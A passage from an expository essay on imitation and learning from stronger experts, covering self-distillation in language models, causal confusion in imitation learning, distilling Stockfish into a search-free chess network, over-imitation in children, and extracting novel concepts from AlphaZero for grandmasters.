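The same gap occurs in on-policy self-distillation, a way of training language models to solve mathematical problems. A single model is both student and teacher. As the student, it gets only the problem and writes a solution. As the teacher, it also gets a worked solution, and at each word of the student's attempt it assigns probabilities to the possible next words. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

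*PAST* (2026) proves that a perfect teacher of this kind may teach its student nothing. The task is to write ten binary digits that are all the same. A student that picks each digit at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher has seen a hidden digit and always recommends it, so it succeeds whenever it writes the string itself. But the hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the student has written so far. The advice therefore averages out to a coin toss, which is how the student already chooses. The student could succeed by repeating its own first digit, but the teacher's advice doesn't teach it to do that.

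Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, measured where the teacher's advantage lies. They cut off students' attempts partway and had either the student or the teacher finish them. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the teacher reached the right answer on 77 percent of the attempts that had originally failed, and the student on 37 percent. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99 and 95 percent. The teacher's advantage is therefore largest where it relies on a solution that the student won't have in a test. About 70 percent of the training nevertheless used attempts that never reached a verified answer. The benefit of the training shrank from 3.05 points for the 1.7-billion model to 0.14 for an 8-billion one.

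Hossain and colleagues' remedy resembles ADVISOR. The student copies the teacher almost exclusively on attempts that reached the right answer, where it could nearly have succeeded alone. This raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points across three model sizes. Closing the imitation gap may not fully explain the gain. Over 60 percent of the two smaller models' ordinary attempts ran out of space before giving an answer, so selecting successful attempts also gives the student more examples of how to finish.

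Other 2026 results also show that seeing the solution isn't enough to make a model a good teacher. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) compares ways of continuing an attempt that has gone wrong. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, continuations chosen by a teacher that had seen the solution succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the student's own choices. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the teacher's choices did no better than the student's. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which such informed teachers lowered the scores of models that reason at length by up to 17 percent in relative terms. The review suggests that a teacher that knows the answer stops hesitating. A student that copies this confidence may stop checking its work, although it still needs to.

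### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can also fail because it has too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a view of the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict the driver's braking well from the light alone, so it may learn to brake only when the light is on. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has to look at the pedestrian, and it drives better.

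De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving experiment that compared two networks, only one of which was given a record of the car's recent path. That network predicted the expert's actions better on held-out data, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in several video games and control tasks by showing the learner its previous action. In Pong, this improved its predictions but worsened its play. Predicting an expert's moves accurately therefore doesn't show that a learner has picked up the reasons for them.

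One approach trains a single network that can act on any subset of its inputs, then tries different subsets and keeps those that earn the most reward. On two simple control tasks, this found the true causes within tens of attempts. The researchers tested it only in simplified settings, mostly with a misleading cue they had added. Checking subsets by asking the expert which action she would take was less reliable and didn't work in the Atari games. *GABRIL* (2025) gives the learner a hint about which cues matter by using recordings of where people look while they act.

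People rarely make the brake-light mistake because they know what brake lights are for. They are more prone to this kind of mistake when they can't understand an expert's reasons. Someone copying AlphaGo might notice that it plays shoulder hits on the fifth line but miss what made the move good on a particular board. Inferring the expert's goal doesn't remove the problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes robot experiments in which reward functions learned from people's preferences depended on irrelevant features, even with many comparisons.

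### Methods the learner can't carry out

A learner might see everything that the expert sees, attend to the right things, and still be unable to do what she does. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for this in language models. They trained ten student models on written solutions to 7,500 mathematical problems and averaged each student's scores on five tests. One comparison set long solutions, full of checking and backtracking, against short ones. The other set solutions from a large model against solutions from a small one. These are some of the results for the Qwen2.5 family, where the names give the number of parameters in billions:

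| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from the simpler solutions, while the largest learned much more from the long ones. Differences of less than a point mean little, because one question on the hardest test moves the average by about 0.7 points.

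To remedy this, Li and colleagues mix one part long solutions with four parts short ones. The 3B student averaged 45.9 after training on this mix, compared with 40.3 for long solutions alone and 43.4 for short ones alone. More than half of the improvement over short solutions came from one test, on which the student's score rose from 37.5 to 45. That would be three more correct answers on a test of 40 questions, so the advantage of mixing is less certain than the averages suggest.

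Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran Li and colleagues' experiments with the same code and data, and added each student's score from before training. In most cases, training on a teacher's solutions had made the student worse, so the original comparison had mostly measured which teacher did less harm. They also point out that Li and colleagues used only problems that both teachers had solved, which removed the stronger teacher's advantage on hard problems.

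Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the students had a lot to learn and used every problem that each teacher had solved. Training on the solutions now usually helped. When they compared large and small teachers, it helped consistently on 11 tasks, 8 of which showed signs of a capacity limit. When they compared long and short solutions, only 2 of 10 such tasks did. Where the teachers differed a lot in ability, the stronger one's students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct solutions and not because its reasoning was better to learn from. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, but they make the capacity limit look like a smaller practical problem than the 2025 paper suggested.

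A student may also be able to work up to a strong teacher. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) has students learn from simpler teachers first and stronger ones later. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers learners that can never fully match the expert. Such a learner will make some mistakes, so it has to try things out to discover which ones are serious. The paper compares the expert's route to a tightrope, and recommends that the learner also practise starting from places along good routes that it is able to follow.

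### Chess without search

Copying can work very well when the teacher supplies more than its chosen moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which looks many moves ahead. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, spending a twentieth of a second per move. This gave them 15 billion estimates to train on. To play, the network estimates the value of each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without searching ahead.

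The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, most of which weren't in its training data. Memorising positions can't explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position the network hasn't seen.

The network was still weaker than its teacher. Against other programs on Lichess, it was rated 2299 and its teacher 2713, even with the same twentieth of a second per move. In the researchers' tournament, the gap was 412 points, which implies an expected score of about 9 percent for the network against its teacher. A chess master who reviewed the network's games found occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

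The network also had trouble finishing games. Its input is only the current board, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. This missing history is a small imitation gap. Because the training data valued every forced win at 100 percent, the network might also start one winning plan, switch to another, and sometimes fail to win at all. To fix this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move when the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99 percent chance of winning and Stockfish agreed. The grandmaster-level player therefore used some search, but only in positions that were already won.

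In a test with smaller networks, one that copied only Stockfish's chosen moves solved 66 percent of puzzles, while one that copied Stockfish's estimates of the value of every legal move solved 83 percent. Most of this difference seems to come from the amount of data, since a typical position provides about 30 estimates, one for each legal move, but only one best move. An expert who rates every possible move therefore gives a learner far more data than one who only plays.

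### People and chimpanzees

From early childhood, people copy actions they don't understand. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children of three and four how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. Some steps did nothing, such as poking the stick into the top of the box, where a barrier kept it from the reward. According to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, both groups copied all the steps when the box was opaque. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees tended to skip the useless steps, but the children kept copying them, which psychologists call over-imitation.

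Adults also copy unnecessary steps. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a puzzle box in Edinburgh Zoo and had someone posing as a visitor open it with unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who tried it afterwards, unaware that they were in an experiment, copied every unnecessary step. They may have had reasons that the experimenters didn't consider. *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?* notes that a step that is obviously useless to the box's designer may not seem so to an onlooker, and that people copy fewer such steps when they are short of time.

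Even infants copy some actions more readily than others. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who switched on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free and resting on the table, 69 percent of the infants later used their foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around her, only 21 percent did. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had looked for a reason for what she did. If her hands were busy, that explained why she used her forehead, but if they were free, using her forehead might matter in some way the infants didn't know about. Other researchers have since proposed a simpler explanation, that infants find the movement easier to copy from someone whose hands are resting on the table.

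Communities can benefit from methods that none of their members understand. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes people in the Amazon who spend days scraping, washing and boiling bitter manioc, a root that releases cyanide. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining poison causes harm over years. Someone who tried skipping the other steps would therefore conclude that they were unnecessary.

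In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested in a laboratory whether people can improve a technology without understanding how it works. People in chains of five took turns moving weights along the spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a slope faster, each starting with the previous person's last two designs. The wheels got faster along the chains, but the participants' understanding of what made them faster did not improve. When participants could also pass on a theory, the theories were usually incomplete and narrowed the range of designs the next person tried.

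*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* attributes this kind of improvement to people copying the solutions that work best. That is easier than judging an expert's moves, because anyone can see which wheel is faster. The evidence is also mixed. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* mentions a second experiment with the same method in which understanding did help. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* objects that all the participants had learned some physics at school.

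### When to copy blindly

Copying without understanding makes sense if the method has a good record, you can carry it out in full, and your circumstances match the demonstrator's in the ways that matter. It makes most sense when experimenting would be slow or dangerous, as with manioc. A puzzling step that takes an hour and has only a 1 percent chance of mattering is still worth doing if skipping it could make you ill for more than 100 hours.

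Copying makes much less sense when the demonstrator is responding to something you can't see. One warning sign is that she acts differently in situations that look identical to you, as the expert does with the doors. She may be choosing at random, but if she isn't, it's better to ask what she is looking at, or to fall back on a safer method of your own, like entering the code. You won't get this warning if the hidden fact stayed the same while you watched. For example, the courier's shortcut might have a gate that happened to be open every time.

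Copying also becomes riskier when circumstances change. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies learners that can stop copying when the environment may no longer match the one in the demonstrations. A person who understands the method can also adapt it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes this point with Plato's example of a traveller to the city of Larissa, who is better off knowing why a road is the right one as well as which road to take. If a notice at the fork says the gate is locked, someone who knows why the courier turned right will go left, while someone who has only memorised her turns has no reason to think the notice matters.

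## Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

A learner who has memorised a human expert's moves can still ask her why she made them. AlphaZero can't answer questions, but researchers can record every number its network computes while evaluating a position. If they can find the reasons for its moves in those numbers, a weaker player could learn the reasons as well as the moves.

AlphaZero's network passes a chess position through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, and the final layers turn these into a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. The list for one layer can have 16,384 entries, too many for a person to interpret by looking at them.

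### Probing for human concepts

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the activations for ideas that chess players already use. Their tool was the linear probe, a formula that tries to read one known concept off one layer. If $z$ is the list of activations for a position, the probe predicts the concept's value as

$$g(z) = w \cdot z + b$$

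Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, not the network. If the probe then predicts the concept accurately in positions it hasn't seen, the layer must contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The researchers programmed 116 concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops, and took others, such as king safety, from the formula that an older version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions. Probes for many of these concepts did poorly on the untrained network and improved sharply after about 32,000 training steps. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so it learned rough equivalents of these concepts on its own.

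In a related test, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's estimate of the result using only how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one side had. After 128,000 training steps, the weight for each piece came close to the value beginners learn, where a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop about three.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the concept. Stockfish's imbalance measure, for instance, depends on the mix of pieces each side has. A probe can read imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last layer before the network splits into its two outputs, and imbalance has almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation.

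Probes also need labelled positions, so they can find only concepts that people have already named and programmed. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. The later layers must therefore be involved in selecting the move or computing something the probes didn't test for. As AlphaZero grew stronger, its activations first matched Stockfish's assessment of threats more closely, then less closely. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that splits activations into components without using labels, but they couldn't explain most of the components in the later layers.

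### What only the machine knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. Their earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), describes the work at greater length. The team calls what people know $H$ and what the machine knows $M$. Probes are used to study the overlap, $M \cap H$, but Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in $M - H$, and they give move 37 as an example.

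$M - H$ includes both knowledge that people don't have and new ways of reasoning with knowledge they do have. It excludes any advantage that comes purely from computing power.

A concept here is a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. In the network, it is represented by a concept vector $v$, a direction in the activations $z$ of one layer. The larger $v \cdot z$ is, the more strongly the concept is present. A probe uses the same kind of weighted sum, but nobody has labelled any positions here, so $v$ has to be found without labels.

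### Finding a direction without labels

The method gets $v$ from AlphaZero's own preferences. When AlphaZero searches, it settles on one continuation and rejects others. If it prefers the chosen line because that line contains more of some concept, then $v \cdot z$ should be higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore look for

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

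where $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations $t$ moves into the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the list at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step $j$.

The quantity $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$. Minimizing it tends to set most entries to zero, so $v$ depends on few activations, which is meant to leave out anything irrelevant.

The condition on $t$ requires the concept to be stronger at every depth for 5 or 10 moves, counting both players' moves. The researchers wanted concepts that guide a whole plan, so a line that only ends well isn't enough. The condition on $j$ adds rejected lines that branch off at later points, which rules out more directions that would fit by chance.

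When two lines are about equally good, nothing can be learned from AlphaZero's choice between them, so the researchers used only rejected lines that AlphaZero rated clearly lower or had explored clearly less. If a plan works by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. For a concept that matters to only one player, they compared only every second position.

As written, the formula has a useless solution, $v = 0$, which satisfies every inequality and gives the smallest possible sum. A working version has to exclude it, for example by requiring the left side of each inequality to exceed the right by at least 1. Apart from excluding zero, this requirement only sets the scale of $v$.

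Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer has three activations. After the first move, they are higher on the chosen line than on the rejected one by 2, 3 and 0. After the second move, the differences are 2, −1 and 1. With a margin of 1, the best solution is $v = (0.5, 0, 0)$. The second activation has the largest difference after the first move, but $v$ gives it zero weight because it is lower on the chosen line after the second.

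In the real problem, a single position supplies at most a few dozen inequalities, while a vector for layer 19 has 16,384 adjustable entries. Some $v$ will therefore almost always satisfy the inequalities, whether or not it represents anything.

The researchers first checked whether the method could find concepts that people had already labelled. They tested the resulting vectors on new positions, where a random direction would satisfy about half the inequalities. In layer 19, the vectors satisfied 99 percent of the inequalities for the presence of a given piece, 92 percent for themes from a set of strategic puzzles, and 76 percent for Stockfish's concepts. Pushing the network's activations in the direction of a puzzle theme could also help it solve puzzles on that theme, especially when the vector had done well on new positions. So at least some of these vectors affect AlphaZero's moves,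 which a probe alone can't establish.

### Filtering the candidates

Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, when it was already very strong. They compared the final version with an earlier one rated 75 Elo points lower, against which the final version would be expected to score about 61 percent. From 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself, they kept the 3,974 positions in which the two versions preferred different moves, and searched for concepts only in those positions.

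Next they tested whether each concept was teachable. They looked for other positions that satisfied the same inequalities with the same $v$, and called these the concept's prototypes. Finding prototypes is weak evidence by itself. If a random direction had an even chance of satisfying each inequality, it would satisfy five in a row in about 3 percent of positions, or more than 900 of the 30,000 they sampled.

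The researchers therefore tested whether studying some of a concept's prototypes helps a student with the others. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then counted how often the two versions chose the same move on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

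Students trained on prototypes of the concepts shown in the paper learned much faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of teaching, since ordinary training has to discover good moves and the students were given them. The students also improved on random positions, more than students trained on such positions did, so some of the benefit may come from prototypes being good practice in general.

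This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. Schut and colleagues report the figure along with the rule for choosing the student, so it isn't clear how many failed because teaching didn't work and how many because no suitable student existed.

The last filter was novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and worked out the main directions in which each set varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the first $k$ directions of each set:

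$$\text{novelty}_k(v) = \min_{\beta} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \beta_i u_i^{H} \Big\|^2 - \min_{\gamma} \Big\| v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \gamma_i u_i^{A} \Big\|^2$$

Here $u_i^{H}$ are the directions from human games and $u_i^{A}$ are those from AlphaZero's. The score is positive if AlphaZero's games give the better reconstruction. They kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

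The novelty filter is less demanding than it sounds. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect those games to reconstruct them better than human games. Both sets of positions also went through AlphaZero's network, so the filter compares the positions that people and AlphaZero reach and doesn't measure what a grandmaster understands about them.

### How much the rank comparison proves

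Before filtering, Schut and colleagues looked for signs that AlphaZero's games contain anything new. They compared the ranks of the two sets of activations, where rank is the number of independent directions in which a set varies, and informally treated rank as a stand-in for the number of concepts.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
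| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have about 5 percent more directions in layer 19, the last layer that both outputs share, and about 3 percent more in layer 23, which leads to the move probabilities. The researchers note that the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games, so a greater variety of positions doesn't seem to explain the difference.

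I don't think the input rank can settle that. It mostly reflects which pieces appear on which squares, and depends little on how they combine. Once a pawn on h6 and a queen on d4 have each appeared somewhere, a position with both adds almost nothing to the input rank, but later layers may respond to the combination. AlphaZero's games could simply contain more unusual combinations. The figures also come without a margin of error, and a higher rank doesn't mean AlphaZero's directions include all the human ones.

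This is weak evidence that AlphaZero has concepts people lack, but it is a reasonable guide to which layers to search. The researchers used it to choose layers 19 and 23.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

One of the surviving concepts produced a puzzle in which White has to make its ninth move. A grandmaster chose 9.Be3 (bishop to the square e3), a natural move that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero's move was 9.Bg5, which puts the bishop two squares further up the board, where a black pawn can chase it away by advancing to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3, the square the grandmaster chose.

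This doesn't put White behind, even though it looks like a waste of time, because each side has used one move. The only change is that Black's pawn now stands on h6. If Black later castles, moving the king to that side of the board, one of the pawns that shelter it will already have moved.

In one continuation, the players exchange knights and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White could save the queen but instead takes the knight, lets the bishop take the queen, and captures the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White has no immediate checkmate and keeps bringing out its pieces. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White has the better position. If White had played 9.Be3 at once, the pawn would still be on its original square and the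 same sacrifice would lose.

The sacrifice is memorable, but in AlphaZero's main line Black exchanges a knight first, both sides keep their queens, and White is slightly better. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster gave a more ordinary reason for 9.Bg5. With the pawn on h6, one of Black's natural plans works less well, and White can use the pawn as a target for an attack.

Another puzzle for the same concept looks quite different. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2, which stops a black knight from advancing and prepares to push a pawn from in front of White's king. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as improving one's pieces and restricting the opponent's while exploiting weaknesses, but acknowledge that the exact link between the puzzles isn't obvious.

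To help interpret the new concepts, the researchers linked them to labelled ones in a network whenever one concept's presence helped predict another's. The concept behind these two puzzles was linked to "space" (controlling more of the board) and to recapturing pieces. A student trained on one concept improved more on linked concepts than on unlinked ones. However, the network contained 29 percent of all possible links, so a link to "space" narrows down the concept's meaning only a little.

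### New ideas, or known ideas with new weights

A player could describe everything in the 9.Bg5 example in existing chess vocabulary. Players have long provoked pawn moves to create weaknesses and sacrificed pieces to expose a king. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. People learn opening rules such as controlling the centre, bringing out the pieces and getting the king to safety. AlphaZero seems to give less weight to safety and the value of its pieces, and more to space and active pieces.

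In Haug and colleagues' terms, the teaching risk is zero when only the learner's weights are wrong. So if AlphaZero's novelty is mostly in the weights, grandmasters could in principle learn it just by watching.

But a combination of known features can itself be a feature, so the two aren't sharply distinct. Schut and colleagues add that any description in words will make a concept sound familiar, because the words refer to ideas people already have. One test would be to give some players only general advice, such as to value space more and material less, and give others the prototypes. If the advice worked just as well, the vector would have added little. The team did show prototypes with AlphaZero's solutions to four grandmasters, who then found more of its moves in new puzzles.

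Some of the differences may come from AlphaZero's goal rather than its knowledge. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced the draw at once. A grandmaster called this wrong in practice, because Black could have kept playing without risk and given White a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training assumes an equally strong opponent and gives it no reason to prefer one drawing move to another. A student who mistook this move for superhuman knowledge and copied it would learn to give up winning chances against people.

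The method also assumes that each concept corresponds to a direction. Probes give this some support, since many human concepts are directions, but they can't find the concepts that aren't. Suppose one activation is 1 or −1 depending on which side of the board White is attacking, and another is 1 or −1 depending on which side Black's king is on. The concept "White is attacking on the side where Black's king is" holds when the two numbers are equal. No direction $v$ scores both matching cases above both mismatched ones, because the two matching scores add up to zero, and so do the two mismatched scores. The method would find this concept only if some layer had already combined the two numbers into one. Schut and colleagues accept that they may miss concepts of this kind. They also look for one concept per plan, although a plan may depend on several.

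Because the student was an earlier AlphaZero, with the same design and training method as the teacher, it may easily pick up things that people can't, a possibility the researchers note. The filter may also have discarded ideas that a person could have grasped from an explanation but a network couldn't learn from a small set of positions.

The study also treats AlphaZero's move as the right answer throughout. The researchers checked the puzzles they gave to grandmasters, for example by confirming that games AlphaZero played against itself from a position ended about as well as it had predicted. But a program playing both sides may repeat its own error, as with the Go programs that misjudge large loops of stones. A blind spot that AlphaZero acquired late in training could therefore pass as a teachable, novel concept.

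A separately trained AlphaZero might not learn the same concepts. McGrath and colleagues trained the system four times and compared how each network replied to the Ruy Lopez, a common opening. Black has two main replies, which players now consider about equally good. Two of the networks gave one move a probability of around 90 percent, and the other two gave the other move a probability nearly as high. A strong preference in one network can therefore be an accident of training. Finding the same concept in several separately trained networks would be better evidence that it reflects something about chess.

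### Looking ahead inside the network

A move may also be good because of something the player found by calculating further, which no general concept explains. AlphaZero's search does most of this calculation, but its network may do some too. McGrath and colleagues found a hint of this in a probe's largest errors. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish's formula did, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. The network seemed to have taken the coming capture into account.

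Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They ran its network without the search on tactical puzzles that have one clearly best line and are hard to judge without thinking ahead. Replacing the activations for a single square had an unusually large effect on the network's preference for the correct move when a piece would land on that square later in the line. Switching off a single connection that carries information between two squares also had an unusually large effect.

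The network therefore uses information about future moves when choosing the current one, at least in puzzles like these. Jenner and colleagues didn't work out the algorithm or test whether the network compares different sequences of moves, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several sequences. The study also found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, but that this varies a great deal between positions.

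The network may look ahead and still not play the move its look-ahead supports. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats these tests on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then lose. It concludes that the network's learned preferences for moves that are likely to be good can override its look-ahead. An observer who found the right plan in the middle of the network would then mispredict the network's move. Schut and colleagues partly avoid this problem by taking their concepts from layers near the output and comparing lines that the full search had chosen.

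Look-ahead makes a concept vector harder to interpret. If the network has calculated that a queen will be captured, the activations on the chosen line may differ from those on the rejected line for that reason alone. The vector could then represent the fact that a calculation works out, which would be of little use to a person who can't do the calculation.

### Features on particular squares

More recently, researchers have broken activations into many small features and looked at where on the board each one is active. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (*Chessformer*, 2026) designed a network that processes the 64 squares as separate units, so that researchers can trace each activation to a square. They trained a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the computation of two of the first network's layers using features, only a few of which are active at a time.

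Many of the features have simple descriptions. One responds to an enemy knight that can't safely move because a bishop is attacking something valuable behind it, and another to a square from which the player's knight could give check. The researchers couldn't make sense of some features from whole positions, but understood them once they saw which squares were involved. To avoid choosing only the best examples, they annotated the first features in each layer, where the features are in arbitrary order. Of the 38 they describe, they couldn't interpret six and could only partly interpret a seventh.

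That rate is impressive, but Monroe and colleagues chose the two layers partly because early tests suggested these were the easiest to interpret. The features also come from Maia-3, a model trained to predict human moves, so we would expect them to be human concepts. They call their interpretability results preliminary. Monroe and colleagues also built a version of the design for Leela that raised the program's strength by more than 100 Elo points, so other researchers could now look for features in a network that plays far better than people. Those researchers would have to decide whether a feature nobody can describe is a new idea, a mixture of old ones or noise.

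### Words for machine concepts

Even if someone finds a new idea and can recognise it reliably, people would still need a way to talk about it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which shares an author, Kim, with both AlphaZero studies, argues that people should invent words for machine concepts and teach machines words for human ones. A useful new word, it says, has to be general enough to apply in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise. "Good move" is too vague, and a word for one exact chess position is too narrow.

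As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied. This showed that a person can give a machine a new word, but because people already understand what both words stand for, it did not test the harder task of giving people a word for something only the machine recognises.

Schut and colleagues taught with examples, so they didn't need to put the concepts into words. This suits chess players, who are used to learning from sets of puzzles on a theme. A name such as "fork", for one piece attacking two others at once, is useful because players who have seen a few forks agree on what counts as another. A name for the idea behind 9.Bg5 would be useful in the same way only if people who had studied some of its prototypes could pick out the others from a mixed set of positions and agree on which ones belonged.

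## What people have learned from stronger programs

Schut and colleagues found concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach some of them to four grandmasters. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess website Lichess, names the grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion; Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title in 2024; Hou Yifan, a former women's world champion; and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

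### The grandmaster experiment

Each grandmaster first chose moves in a set of puzzles, then reviewed the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each phase had four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, so each grandmaster saw 36 or 48 puzzles, including 12 or 16 repeats.

Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages. With 12 or 16 puzzles in a phase, only these counts fit:

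| Grandmaster | Before seeing solutions | New puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

The four grandmasters therefore solved 11 more puzzles in total, and five of those came from the one who had started with none right. The 104 answers aren't independent, because each grandmaster answered several puzzles on the same concept. If they were, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 percent of the time, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. All four improved, which would happen one time in 16 if each were as likely to get worse as better.

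The grandmasters did not learn one of the concepts. The test had four puzzles per concept, so a grandmaster's score on a single concept could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. These scores are too coarse to establish why some concepts are harder to learn than others.

Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may not have learned the concepts. The experiment had no control group, such as grandmasters who spent the same time on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. This matters because the computer students trained on prototypes also got better at random positions. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the first ones. Giving half the players the two sets in the opposite order would have controlled for that, though not well with only four players.

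The scoring is a bigger problem. The puzzles came from positions where a slightly weaker AlphaZero preferred a different move, and in some of them, like the one with 9.Bg5, the natural move is wrong. A grandmaster who learned only to distrust the natural move could score higher without grasping any concept. Adding positions where the natural move is right would expose this. Agreeing with AlphaZero also isn't the same as playing better. In the drawn endgame, a grandmaster had good practical reasons to reject AlphaZero's move. A better measure would be how often a player wins or draws from the position after choosing a move.

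The 2025 journal version of Schut and colleagues' study still includes four grandmasters. They conclude in the abstract that "machine-guided discovery and teaching is possible at the highest human level". A few successes could support this claim, but only if the concepts the grandmasters were taught caused them.

### Seventy years of professional Go

Go offers much more data, although nobody controlled who learned what. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking only the first 60 moves of each game. For every position, they had KataGo choose its own move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They scored each human move as

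$$\text{quality} = 100 - (w_{\text{KataGo}} - w_{\text{human}})$$

where the two $w$'s are the estimated chances of winning, in percent. If KataGo's move would win 52 percent of the time and the player's move 49 percent, the player scores 97.

The quality of professional Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

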